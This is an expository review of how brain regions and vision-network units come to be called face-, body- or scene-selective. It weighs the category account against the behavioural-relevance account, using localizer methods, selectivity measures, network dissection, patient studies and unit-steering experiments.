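# Category Selectivity and Goal Relevance in Visual Cortex and Vision Networks

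## How a brain region or a network unit comes to be called selective

Category selectivity is the tendency of a region of visual cortex, or a unit in an artificial vision network, to respond more to one class of images, such as faces, than to the other images in a test. Around the turn of the century, neuroscientists found regions of the human brain selective for faces, scenes and bodies, in roughly the same places in nearly everyone. Machine-learning researchers later found units with similar preferences in networks trained to sort photographs, and called them face detectors or scene detectors. Researchers still disagree about what such names imply. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, argued that the brain regions are better described by the visual properties that matter for behaviour, and that these depend on what the viewer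 is trying to do. The journal version appeared in 2025, in the same issue as a commentary on it by Wen and Bi (2025), *Visual cortex through the lens of language*.

The best-known case in the brain is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe. Show people faces in a scanner, then show them objects, and the patch responds more to the faces. For a case in a network, take ResNet-50, an image classifier that learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, showed it faces, bodies, places, words and scrambled pictures. In one late layer, 2.01% of the units responded significantly more to faces than to anything else in the set, although nobody had trained the network to classify faces. (A unit is one element of a layer whose activation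 a researcher can read out.)

Researchers decide whether to call a patch of cortex or a network unit face-selective by comparing its average response to faces with its average response to something else. This comparison does not test what the patch or unit is for.

### The regions

The human regions lie in occipitotemporal cortex, the part of visual cortex that runs along the lower and outer sides of the brain. Its lower part is called ventral temporal cortex. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun described the fusiform face area in 1997. A year later, Epstein and Kanwisher reported the parahippocampal place area, which responded strongly to scenes, weakly to single objects and not at all to faces. It responded as strongly to an empty room as to the same room furnished. In 2001, Downing, Jiang, Shuman and Kanwisher reported the extrastriate body area, on the outer surface of the brain. According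 to MIT News, it responded to hands, feet, elbows and even stick figures, but much less to stick figures whose parts no longer made a human shape.

The body area responded no more strongly to human faces than to inanimate objects, so "body" here excludes the face. Such names are shorthand for a pattern of results and often leave out its limits.

Peelen (2024), *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience*, maps a neighbour with a similar preference for each of the three regions: an occipital face area, a fusiform body area and a second scene region in the transverse occipital sulcus. Peelen also reports that the regions are commonly grouped by what people do with the images, with faces and bodies linked to social life and scenes to navigation. The preferences themselves are fairly well established. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, scanned 12 people while they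 looked at scenes and 19 categories of object, the broadest survey of its kind at the time, and again found that each of the three regions responded most to the category it is named after.

### The localizer

The position of each region varies too much between brains for researchers to find it from anatomy alone. They therefore locate it in each participant with a localizer, a short standard test that compares responses to a few image classes. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent localizer in detail.

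1. A participant lies in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a slow stand-in for neural activity, and watches blocks of video. Each block lasts 22 seconds and holds seven clips of a single class: faces, bodies, scenes, objects or strings of consonants. Ten such blocks and three rests make a run of 274 seconds, and a full session has five runs.
2. Software divides the brain into voxels, here cubes of tissue 2 mm on a side. For every voxel it fits a model of how blood flow would rise and fall if that voxel responded to each class. The fit gives one response estimate per class.
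3. The researchers subtract. For the face regions the contrast is faces minus objects, for the scene regions scenes minus objects, and so on. Every voxel receives a significance value for the difference.
4. Inside a generous anatomical outline from earlier work, they keep the 10% of voxels with the strongest significance. Those voxels now count as this person's fusiform face area.
5. They measure the response of the chosen voxels again, in runs that played no part in the choosing.

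The last step avoids circular reasoning by using fresh data to test whether the preference is real. Even in pure noise, the voxels with the highest face-minus-object scores will appear to prefer faces in the data used to select them. The preference was real in Marvi and colleagues' data, where all 20 participants had a right fusiform face area by a strict criterion of at least ten voxels at p < 0.001. Eighteen had a right place area, 18 had a right body area, and only 12 had a right occipital face area.

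How selective a region such as the face area looks also depends partly on which voxels researchers include. When Marvi and colleagues used the top 10% of voxels, most of their regions responded about twice as strongly to their preferred class as to any other. Selectivity was weak when they used every voxel in the outline, which is deliberately drawn too large.

The comparison class matters at least as much. In *Properties of face localizer activations and their application*, comparing faces with houses or landscapes revealed the fusiform face area in both hemispheres, whereas comparing faces with mixed objects revealed only the right one. The paper suggests this may be because a block of spoons, hats and irons varies in shape, use and association in a way that a block of faces doesn't. Whatever the reason, the same left-hemisphere patch counts as selective or not depending on which images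 faces are compared with. Localizers use only a handful of classes and don't test responses to other kinds of image, which is the root of Ritchie and colleagues' complaint that the field undersamples what people see.

The contrast also leaves out the participant's task. In the standard localizer for faces and scenes, people press a button when a picture repeats. In Marvi and colleagues' version, they keep their eyes on the videos while judging sounds, for instance whether the end of a story is consistent with its beginning. Neither design has participants look at the same face for two different visual purposes.

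### Putting a number on selectivity

A contrast yields a difference in arbitrary units, which makes it hard to compare one region with another, and harder still to compare a brain with a network. Researchers often use the selectivity index instead, (A − B)/(A + B), where A is the mean response to the preferred class and B is the mean response to the comparison class. If a region's response is 3 to faces and 1 to objects, the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. Equal responses give 0, and no response to objects gives 1. A twofold preference, like the one Marvi and colleagues found, gives about 0.33.

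The division removes the effect of overall strength, so responses of 4.5 and 1.5 also give 0.5. If attention raised every response by half, the index would not change. A study can therefore find that a manipulation left selectivity unchanged even though it changed the responses. Adding a constant does change the index. Adding 1 to responses of 3 and 1, for example, lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33. This is a problem in fMRI, where the signal has no natural zero and is measured against a baseline, such as staring at a cross on an empty screen. The response to the weaker class can fall below that baseline. With 3 for faces and −1 for objects, the formula gives 2, which has no useful interpretation.

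The index also leaves out responses to any class other than A and B. A region that responds at 3 to faces, 1 to objects and 2.9 to bodies scores 0.5 for faces against objects but 0.02 for faces against bodies. A reader who sees only the first score will think the region is selective for faces.

Spread is missing as well, and that is the reason some researchers prefer d-prime (d′), a measure from signal detection theory. It divides the difference between the two means by the typical scatter within each class:

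d′ = (mean of A − mean of B) / √((variance of A + variance of B)/2)

With means of 3 for faces and 1 for objects, the index is 0.5 however much the responses to individual pictures vary, but d′ changes with that variation. If the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 2, and only about one object in 44 evokes a stronger response than the average face, if the responses are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ drops to 1 and the proportion rises to about one object in six. d′ is therefore more informative about whether a later stage could tell faces from objects by this response alone, though it also depends on the choice of A and B.

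Many studies of networks report another measure, the share of units that pass a significance test. This share and the strength of selectivity can move in opposite directions. Lu and Wang trained the same ResNet further, on the same photographs, to produce numerical codes for language as well as class labels. The share of face-selective units in the late layer rose from 2.01% to 7.01%, but the average selectivity index of such units was lower than in the original network, particularly in the later layers. Lu and Wang found the same pattern in CLIP, a network that learned from pictures paired with text. Whether language made these networks more or less face-selective therefore depends on the measure. Ritchie and colleagues make a similar point about the brain literature, where researchers use "selective" in several non-equivalent senses.

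### How units get their labels

Lu and Wang adapted a brain localizer to a network. They recorded every unit's activation to each picture, called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other four classes, and confirmed the preference on held-out pictures. Their set contains no ordinary objects, the class that brain localizers rely on most, so a unit that responds to clocks and dinner plates as strongly as to faces could still pass the test. The scrambled pictures are meant to catch units driven by simple visual properties, and Lu and Wang take them to rule out low- and mid-level features. That seems too strong, because scrambling a photograph of a face destroys its curves and layout along with its category, so a unit that responds to curves would also pass.

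A network unit can pass the same test as a brain region without being its counterpart. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty ran a standard human localizer on 35 networks and found that their selectivity differs systematically from that of human visual cortex.

An older approach needs no classes chosen in advance. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that excite a given unit most. If nearly all show table lamps, they call it a lamp unit. Researchers found such a unit in a network that had learned only to classify places. The equivalent in the brain would be to name a region after the fifteen photographs that excite it most. This method measures only the top of the unit's range, and only for the images in the collection. It doesn't show how many lamps fail to excite the unit,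 or what else excites it moderately.

A researcher can also synthesise an image instead of using the collection, a technique called activation maximization. The procedure starts from an image such as noise and alters the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, using the same kind of gradient calculation that trains the network. The result can reveal a preference that no photograph in the collection would. But it shows only one extreme of the unit's responses, and often looks unlike any photograph. With either method, someone has to look at the images and decide what they have in common.

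Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out to replace that onlooker with a score. They assembled a data set in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of some 1,200 concepts appears: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional network, meaning a single filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, and its output is a coarse map of where in the picture the filter responded. (Lu and Wang, by contrast, counted each filter at each position separately, so percentages from the two kinds of study do not compare.) The scoring goes like this. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole data set. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and keep the area above that level. Then compare this area with the area people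 marked for a concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the relevant images:

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, they name the unit after the one with the highest score.

Suppose a unit's strong activity covers 1,000 pixels across the data set, marked faces cover 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,800 pixels and the score is about 0.053, so the unit qualifies as a face detector even though four fifths of its strongest activity falls outside faces. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank against one another, so 0.04 is reasonable for comparing networks, but it is a weaker basis for saying what any one unit does. Most units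 still fall below this cut-off for every concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet, the most interpretable architecture by Bau and colleagues' own count, only a small fraction of units pass for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a unit that detects them.

People marked objects pixel by pixel but gave each scene label to a whole picture, so a unit can be labeled "kitchen" for responding to any part of a kitchen. For example, a unit that responds to ovens would overlap with "kitchen" wherever an oven appears in a kitchen picture.

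Bau and colleagues tested how well automatic labels describe the units of an AlexNet network trained to classify places. They showed raters 15 images per unit, highlighting the patches that activated it most, and included only units for which raters had already accepted a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Part of the shortfall comes from the vocabulary, since a unit that responds to something absent from the data set can't score well. The raters also judged the same extreme patches that the top-image method relies on, so their approval is weak evidence about the rest of the unit's range.

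A larger problem, raised in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is that neither Network Dissection nor activation maximization shows whether a unit has the function its label suggests. A "face" unit's overlap with faces is a correlation, and doesn't show whether removing the unit would disturb what the network does with faces. A single unit may also be the wrong thing to label, a possibility Bau and colleagues tested by rotating a layer's axes.

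All of these procedures also hold the goal fixed. The participant in the scanner does one kind of task throughout. A network like ResNet-50 has no task to change, because the picture is its only input and the same picture always produces the same activations.

### Three readings and two kinds of relevance

An automatic method labelled one unit in the fourth convolutional layer of Bau and colleagues' AlexNet "crosswalk". A person who had looked at the images that activated it most strongly had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the images, but they are different claims about the unit. Researchers disagree about the brain regions in much the same way, but with one more possible description to consider.

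On the category reading, the fusiform face area responds to faces because they are faces, and it carries out processing specific to them. On the feature reading, it responds to visual properties that faces have more of than most objects do, perhaps certain curves or a certain arrangement of parts, and would respond to those properties in anything. Peelen and Downing (2017), in *Category selectivity in human visual cortex*, describe versions of both as the traditional explanations: that category regions arise where related visual features cluster, and that they carry out special computations for recognising a category from any angle. Researchers still defend and test the feature reading. Van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, ask which properties of objects best account for selective responses in the brain and in networks.

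Ritchie and colleagues instead propose behavioural relevance, meaning how much a visible property matters for what the viewer is trying to do. On this reading, the face area responds to any visual information that helps with the tasks people use faces for, such as telling who someone is or where they are looking. Most of that information is in faces, so the region looks like a face region in a test that compares faces with spoons. All three readings predict a stronger response to faces than to objects in a localizer, so a localizer can't show which is correct.

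Behavioural relevance covers two things that are easily confused, lasting relevance and the current goal, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. A property has lasting relevance if it matters to people more or less always. A face, for example, is worth noticing whether or not one is looking for anybody, and evolution, childhood or long practice may have built that importance into the cortex. The current goal is the task a person is pursuing now, and it can change while the image stays the same. Someone looking at a photograph of a friend in a kitchen might be checking the friend's mood or looking for the kettle.

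Lasting relevance and relevance to the current goal require different experiments. Lasting relevance doesn't change from one minute to the next, so a region shaped by it will show the same preferences throughout a scan, as would a region for categories. Telling those two apart requires images whose usefulness doesn't depend on their category, and these are hard to find because the categories that have regions are mostly ones that matter to people. The effect of the current goal is much easier to test, because researchers can show the same photograph during different tasks and see whether the response changes. Marvi and colleagues' participants were busy with sounds, and their face regions still responded most to faces. That counts against any view on which the preference exists only while faces serve the current task, but it is equally consistent with selectivity for lasting relevance and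 selectivity for categories.

In a network, the training task is the obvious counterpart of lasting relevance, and its effects stay in the network's connections after training ends. A current goal needs another input, such as a written question presented with the picture, which some networks have. But the published tests of goal effects in networks have so far measured colour, shape and the relevance of objects, not the face and scene units that prompted the comparison with the brain.

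## The case that selectivity is for categories

Nancy Kanwisher, whose laboratory identified the face, place and body regions, is the best-known defender of the category reading. Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, argued that each of the three is "primarily, if not exclusively, engaged in processing its preferred stimulus class". On this view, the face area processes faces and does little or nothing else, which is a much stronger claim than that it responds more to faces than to spoons. Many imaging studies show only that some activity excites one patch of cortex more than other patches. If doing sums excites one patch the most, reading a map might still excite that patch just as much.

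Each region responds about twice as strongly to its preferred category as to other objects, which is part of the evidence for category selectivity. In 2010 Kanwisher knew of no other object that had evoked more than half the face area's response to faces, provided the scans were fine-grained enough. The preference also holds across images that look very different. The face area responds similarly to photographs, cartoons, schematic drawings and the faces of cats, and the body area responds as strongly to a stick figure as to a photograph of a hand, although the two share no obvious simple visual property.

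Other evidence comes from behavior. The face area responds more strongly when people successfully detect or identify a face. Magnetic pulses over the body area make people worse at perceiving the form of bodies, but not faces or the shapes of objects. People with damage in or near the place area have trouble perceiving the layout of a place and knowing where they are. Kanwisher also judged that the evidence ruled out two rival explanations of the face area: that it makes fine distinctions within any class of object, or that it does so within any class the viewer knows very well.

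Kanwisher grants that specialisation is a matter of degree and that attention can strongly change the activity of these regions. Even imagining a face with closed eyes activates the face area. The category reading therefore allows the response to depend on more than the image, and it is consistent with a stronger response when someone attends to a face. A task that made the face area respond more to kettles than to faces would count against it. Ritchie and colleagues accept that the category effects are robust and dispute only how to interpret them.

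### A search for counterexamples

The finding that no object has evoked more than half the response covers only the objects that researchers have tried. Even the broad survey by Downing and colleagues covered only 19 kinds. If an untested picture of some other object excited the face area more than any face does, that would be strong evidence against the category reading, but no volunteer can stay in a scanner long enough to view millions of pictures. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues, including Kanwisher, therefore built a computer model of each region and used the models to search for such pictures in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021).

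They scanned four people for about ten hours each. After a localizer had found the regions, each person saw 185 photographs of faces, bodies, scenes and objects, at least 20 times apiece, while looking at a small cross and doing nothing else. The researchers then ran the same photographs through an image network and looked for a fixed recipe that would turn its activations into the response of a brain region:

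predicted response = Σₖ wₖ × (average over positions p of mₚ × aₖₚ)

Here aₖₚ is the activation of filter k at position p in the picture, mₚ is the weight on that position, and wₖ is the weight on that filter. They fitted the weights on some of the photographs and tested the predictions on the others. Of the 60 models they tried, a ResNet-50 trained to classify objects did best.

For comparison, ten leading researchers on these regions, out of 30 asked, predicted the responses. Members of the public also arranged the photographs by how face-like, body-like or scene-like they were. The table gives the average correlation of each set of predictions with the measured responses, where 1 would be perfect. For this comparison, the network models were tested on photographs and people that were not in their training data.

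| Source of the prediction | All photographs | Within a single category | Within the region's preferred category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network model | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Ten experts | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Members of the public | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Among faces alone, bodies alone or scenes alone (the right-hand column), typicality judgements barely predicted which picture would evoke the stronger response, whereas the network model predicted this moderately well. So the regions distinguish systematically between members of their own category, in a way the word "face" doesn't capture. Ratan Murty and colleagues accept this, and treat the words and the models as complementary.

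They then ran about 3.45 million images from ImageNet, a collection of places and a collection of faces through the models. For each region, the 5,000 images with the highest predicted responses all clearly showed the category the region is named for, whether faces, bodies or scenes. So did 200 more sampled from the top 100,000. The face collection alone held about 600,000 images, more than enough to fill the top of the list, so they repeated the search for the face and place areas without the face and place collections. The top 5,000 remaining images still all contained faces or places. Finally, they used an image generator to synthesise images with even higher predicted responses, and got recognisable faces, bodies and scenes.

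The localizer picks out the face area by its preference for faces, so the researchers checked whether the search would return faces for anything selected that way. They ran the whole procedure on units in AlexNet. They chose units that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects in the localizer, built a model of those units' average response to the 185 photographs, and ran the search. 85% of the top images were not faces. The search can therefore reveal a misleading label, even for units that have passed the usual test for face selectivity. This is a good reason to trust the name "face area" more than the name "face unit", and it fits the systematic differences between networks and brains that Dipani and Ratan Murty later found.

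The search relied on models' predictions of brain responses. Ratan Murty and colleagues would have scanned people looking at any counterexample, but they found none, so they didn't scan anyone looking at the winning images either. If the face area responds strongly to something that the 185 photographs didn't reveal, the model could miss it. The researchers expected poor predictions for line drawings and for blurred faces that people recognise only from context. The sample of 200 images was also small. If non-faces made up less than about 1.5% of the top 100,000 images, or up to 1,500, the sample could easily have missed them.

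The search has a more basic limit, which it shares with labelling a unit by its top images. It finds only the images at the top of the response range, where the feature reading also predicts faces. The researchers also covered random parts of pictures to see which parts drove the predicted response. Eyes and noses mattered most for the face area, hands and torsos for the body area, and side walls and perspective for the place area. This is evidence that the face area isn't just responding to hair or earrings, but it doesn't help determine whether the area responds to faces or to their features.

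*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes an experiment that further challenges the category reading. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the responses of these regions, but left the region's preferred category out of the training images. The networks mostly came to prefer that category anyway. For example, a network fitted to the face area's responses to non-face images tends to respond most to faces. The researchers infer that the regions respond to some general structure that other images share with the preferred category. If the face area processed faces and chairs in unrelated ways, its responses to chairs should not have helped predict its responses to faces. But the result is compatible with Kanwisher's view, because a region that exists to process faces could still respond weakly to anything that looks a little like a face.

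### People who see distorted faces

If the brain has machinery that works only on faces, damage to it should impair the recognition of faces but not of anything else. For decades researchers looked for such cases among people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising faces. In a well-known set of tests, seven people with lifelong prosopagnosia tried to remember faces, cars, houses, scenes, horses, tools and guns, and three of them were about as accurate as anyone else on everything but faces. However, *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* points out that these three were also unusually slow with non-face images, one of them with all six kinds. The paper argues that difficulties with faces and with objects tend to occur together in lifelong prosopagnosia.

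People with prosopometamorphopsia, a rarer condition, see faces as distorted, with features that stretch, shift, or change in texture or colour. They allow a better test because they can simply report whether an object looks distorted too, while people with prosopagnosia may find it hard to judge how well they recognise objects. In *Two cases of prosopometamorphopsia whose distortions are face-specific in daily life*, Kerns, Mello and Duchaine (2025) showed five people with the condition 100 photographs of faces and 1,020 photographs of objects, two for each of 510 kinds. They chose the pictures partly by using Ratan Murty and colleagues' model of the face area, to give the objects the best chance of looking distorted.

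Two of the five saw distortion in every face and in no object, which matched what they reported from daily life. Since they saw no distortion in 1,020 pictures of objects, the true rate for pictures like these is very unlikely to be above about 0.3%. The other three saw distortion in 42%, 90% and 95% of the faces, and in 2.8%, 27.4% and 36.7% of the objects.

The results for the other three people make it unlikely that all five had a mild distortion of everything, which showed up only in faces because people are very good at noticing when a face is slightly wrong. If all five had the same general problem to different degrees, those who saw the most distortion in faces should also have seen the most in objects. But the two who saw distortion in every face saw it in no objects, while one who saw it in fewer than half of the faces also saw it in some objects.

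This is the best evidence here against a simple feature reading. The objects were meant to include those that the face area responds to most, and a fault in processing features that faces share with objects should have distorted at least a few of them. But the evidence consists of what five people reported seeing, and it doesn't show where in the brain the fault lies.

This evidence doesn't rule out behavioural relevance either. When Mello and Duchaine discussed the patients again in November 2025, they conceded that a goal-based account remains possible. On that account, the mechanism would still work mostly on faces, so a fault in it could leave teapots looking normal. Varying what participants try to do with the same picture would help distinguish the two accounts. If the front of a car began to look distorted only when someone tried to read an expression in it, that would favour the goal-based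 account. If it never looked distorted, even though the person could see the expression, the case for the category account would be stronger.

### Networks that separate faces from objects

Studies of patients can show that face processing is separable, but not why a brain would separate it. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* by training networks to recognise both faces and objects. The early stages of such a network did general visual work, while the later stages divided into parts for faces and parts for objects, although nothing in the design required this. Kanwisher, a co-author, concluded in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like".

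*Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, a later study that used a network of this kind, describes training with a single list of 2,137 possible answers, made up of 1,714 individual people and 423 kinds of object. The network had to identify the person in a picture of a face, but only the kind of thing in a picture of an object. Faces and objects therefore differed in task as well as category, since the network had to tell apart hundreds of very similar faces but sort very different objects. The division inside the network could follow either difference.

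This result is good evidence that a separate face system can arise without anyone building it in, but weaker evidence that the system is for faces as a category. The network was trained partly to recognise people, so faces were relevant throughout training, and someone who thinks selectivity reflects behavioural relevance would have predicted the same division. Training one network to identify individual cars and another only to detect faces would help distinguish the two explanations. Faces and objects also weren't fully separated in training, because many of the object photographs included people.

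### Driving and suppressing face units

Researchers can test directly whether a network uses its face units, by changing the units' activity and seeing what happens to the network's answers. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, did this in Topo-Omni, a network that takes in video, sound and text. They made it from an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, by giving every unit a place on a flat sheet and training neighbouring units to respond alike. For each pair of units in a neighbourhood, they computed how strongly the two activations correlate (r) and how close the two units are on the sheet (d), and added a penalty to the training objective:

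penalty = ½ × (1 − correlation between r and d)

The penalty is smallest when units that are closer together on the sheet respond more similarly. Units with similar preferences therefore cluster, somewhat as they do in cortex, and researchers can target a cluster as they would a brain region.

Using the localizer from Marvi and colleagues, the team found a cluster of 339 units that preferred faces. The cluster's responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. The preference was slight, with a d′ of 0.36. If responses are normally distributed, this means that over a third of the comparison stimuli produced stronger responses than the average face did.

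To intervene on the chosen units, AlKhamissi and colleagues took each unit's average activation for faces and subtracted its average activation for everything else. Adding these differences to the units' activity drives the units towards their usual response to a face, and subtracting them suppresses that response.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues drove 15% of the face-selective units, the network classified nearly every stimulus as a face. Driving the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units reduced the network's accuracy at recognising faces as faces almost to zero, but left its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the body, scene or object units barely affected face recognition. The researchers conclude that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for the perception of faces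 in the network.

The experiment shows that these units matter much more for reporting faces than for reporting other things. No localizer can show this, and it answers the objection that a label such as "face unit" rests on correlation alone. But it doesn't establish that the units encode the category. Suppose a unit responds to two dark spots above a third, in any object. Its activation is 3 for the average face and 1 for the average non-face, and the readout, the later stage that turns activations into an answer, gives "face" whenever the activation is above 2. Adding 2, the difference between the averages, to the unit's response to a shoe raises it from 1 to 3, so the network reports a face. Subtracting 2 from its response to a face lowers it from 3 to 1, so the network misses the face. The same subtraction doesn't make the network misreport a shoe, because the activation only drops further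 below the threshold. This unit detects spots, yet it would pass both of AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests.

This outcome is more likely because the researchers computed the change from the difference between faces and everything else. The change therefore contains whatever distinguishes faces in those units, whether that is the category, a set of features or something useful for recognising people. Similar lesions in networks that learned without category labels raise the same problem.

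A more informative experiment would suppress the face units and then test the network on tasks that need the same visual properties in other objects, such as finding the spots on a domino or comparing the curves of two vases. Failure would suggest that the units carry general features that face recognition also uses. If the network succeeded at all of these tasks but still couldn't recognise a face, that would support the category reading in a way the present experiments don't.

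## The case that selectivity reflects what matters for behaviour

Researchers on both sides of the dispute broadly agree that faces, bodies and scenes have their own patches of cortex because they matter for social life and navigation. Ritchie and colleagues argue that if the patches exist because of what people do with faces and scenes, researchers should describe the patches by those behaviours rather than by the images that activate them. They propose that occipitotemporal cortex represents whatever visible properties help someone plan natural behaviour, such as finding a way through a park or dealing with another person. They still call the research on categories, much of it their own, "incredibly successful".

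Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Visual cortex exists to help people and animals act in their surroundings, so researchers should explain its organisation by what it contributes to action.
2. How much a visible property matters depends on the viewer's goal as well as on what is in view.
3. Any one kind of behaviour draws on properties of many categories of thing, and any one property can serve several kinds of behaviour.
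4. People don't have to categorise a thing before they can use its visible properties.
5. The evidence for category regions comes from comparing a few classes of image during tasks that have little to do with natural behaviour, so it can't show that categories are what organises the cortex.

They conclude that behavioural relevance describes the organisation of this cortex better than category does.

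Few vision scientists would deny that vision evolved to guide action, but the brain could still serve behaviour by sorting visual input into categories for later stages to use. So Ritchie and colleagues also need to show that sorting by category would serve behaviour badly.

### The jogger and the dog

The main example is a jogger in a park who meets a woman walking her dog and can either run past or stop to pet the dog. To run past, it helps to see how far away the trees are, how wet the grass is and how fast the woman is walking. It also helps to see where she is looking, how firmly she holds the leash and whether the dog seems friendly. Petting the dog requires much of the same information, but the dog's mood, the woman's gaze and her grip matter more, and the grass and the trees matter less.

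Ritchie and colleagues draw two lessons from this. One, which they call visual diversity, is that many different kinds of property can serve a single goal. To get past the woman, the jogger uses a material (wet grass), a distance, a direction of gaze, a speed, an animal's temper and the security of a leash. The useful properties also change with the place, since an indoor track has no grass to slip on.

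The other lesson is goal dependence: the same property of an unchanged scene can matter differently under different goals. The dog's friendliness matters to the jogger either way, but someone running past mainly wants to know whether the dog will lunge, while someone about to pet it cares about its temperament in general.

Ritchie and colleagues think category labels hide both points. For instance, many studies of scenes deliberately use photographs without people or animals, so they would leave out the woman, the dog and the leash, which are what the jogger has to get round. This is a fair criticism of the choice of pictures, but it doesn't show that the place area would respond to the dog if the picture included it. A defender of the category reading could say that one region processes the path and another processes the dog.

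Ritchie and colleagues are concerned with relevance to broad classes of behaviour, such as navigation or handling objects, rather than to specific activities such as jogging or petting. This answers the objection that relevance varies with every passing aim, which would make general claims about the cortex impossible. They point out that people who study animals in the wild have the same problem, and deal with it by studying broad classes of behaviour such as foraging or detecting threats.

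That makes the view more manageable but also brings it closer to the category view. People engage in broad classes of behaviour throughout their lives, and some of these involve particular kinds of thing. As Ritchie and colleagues accept, people can socialise only with living agents. A region for social interaction would therefore respond mostly to people and animals, whatever the viewer was doing at the time.

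### Whether the brain has to categorise first

Some researchers count categorisation among the tasks of this cortex, alongside navigation and social interaction. Ritchie and colleagues object that navigation consists of actions people plan and carry out, whereas people rarely categorise things for its own sake outside a laboratory or classroom. Someone looking at a dog also represents it as oblong, brown and furry, which nobody would call behaviour. They therefore treat categorising as a mental process that sometimes serves a goal rather than a goal in itself.

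Ritchie and colleagues deny that people must always categorise a thing before deciding how to act on it. A defender of categories can argue that nobody can decide whether to pet a thing without knowing that it is a dog, but people can see that grass is slick or that a leash is pliable without categorising anything. When they reach for an unfamiliar object, they see that it is rigid before they touch it, and may find out what it is only by handling it. Ritchie and colleagues add that an action usually requires information from several categories at once, which would make separate stores for faces, tools and scenes inefficient.

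The case is convincing for materials and distances. It is weaker for the dog's friendliness, because a swishing tail means different things on a dog and a cat, so reading an animal's mood seems to depend on knowing what kind of animal it is. Ritchie and colleagues note that categorising often interacts with judging materials. Their examples show that people can sometimes do without categories, but not that they do so when looking at faces and bodies, which are the things that have category-selective regions.

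The charge of inefficiency is also hard to assess. Separate stores add work when an action needs all of them, but they save work when many actions need the same one. A person's face helps with greeting, bargaining, flirting and getting out of the way. Identifying the face once, in one place, might take less work than identifying it separately for each purpose.

### An older proposal about networks

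Before Ritchie and colleagues, Peelen and Downing built *Category selectivity in human visual cortex* (2017) around a version of the idea that these regions serve behaviour. They argued against the assumption that ventral temporal cortex is a general system for recognising objects, which turns an image step by step into a description that stays the same from any angle. They thought that everyday tasks need descriptions too different for one such system. A reader has to recognise a letter in any typeface, whereas, as they put it, "hammers do not come in different fonts". Navigation depends much more on boundaries and edges than on colours and textures. We need to ignore a person's posture to recognise them, but attend to it to understand what they are doing.

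Peelen and Downing argue that the need for such different descriptions drove the evolution and development of selective regions. On their account, each region belongs to a wider network for navigation, social life, tool use or reading, and supplies the more perceptual part of the information that network uses. They point out that a patch's pattern of connections with the rest of the brain predicts fairly accurately which category it will prefer.

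Several of the experiments they collected separate the brain's response from the look of the picture. In one, people briefly learned to use complicated new objects as tools. When they later looked at the objects without using them, a tool-selective area on the left side of the brain became active, together with areas involved in using tools. In others, the right fusiform gyrus, which broadly prefers faces, bodies and animals, responded to plain geometric shapes when the shapes moved in a way that made people see them as social agents. The shapes don't look like people, so a preference for the visual features of people would not easily explain this response.

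These experiments less clearly favour behaviour over category. The training taught people what the new objects were for, but it also turned those objects into tools, so the area's response during the scan could still reflect selectivity for tools as a category. The moving triangle raises the same difficulty, because people who treat it as an agent have also, in a sense, classified it as one. Peelen and Downing describe the activity as tied both to interpreting an object as a member of a category and to the thinking or behaviour that goes with the category, and the two changed together in these experiments.

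Peelen and Downing also draw on studies of people blind from birth or soon after. The place area responded selectively when blind people heard words for landmarks or explored miniature scenes by touch. The extrastriate body area became active when they felt bodies with their hands, and an area for written words became active when they read Braille. These people had little or no experience of seeing places, bodies or words, so the organisation can't depend entirely on visual experience. Peelen and Downing infer that it doesn't develop mainly for recognising objects by sight.

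However, the study that found a landmark preference in blind people found no preference for animals in their posterior fusiform gyrus. Peelen and Downing suggest that this region represents properties of animals, including human faces and bodies, that people learn mostly by sight. The argument from blindness is therefore strong for places and tools but weakest for the region most closely tied to faces.

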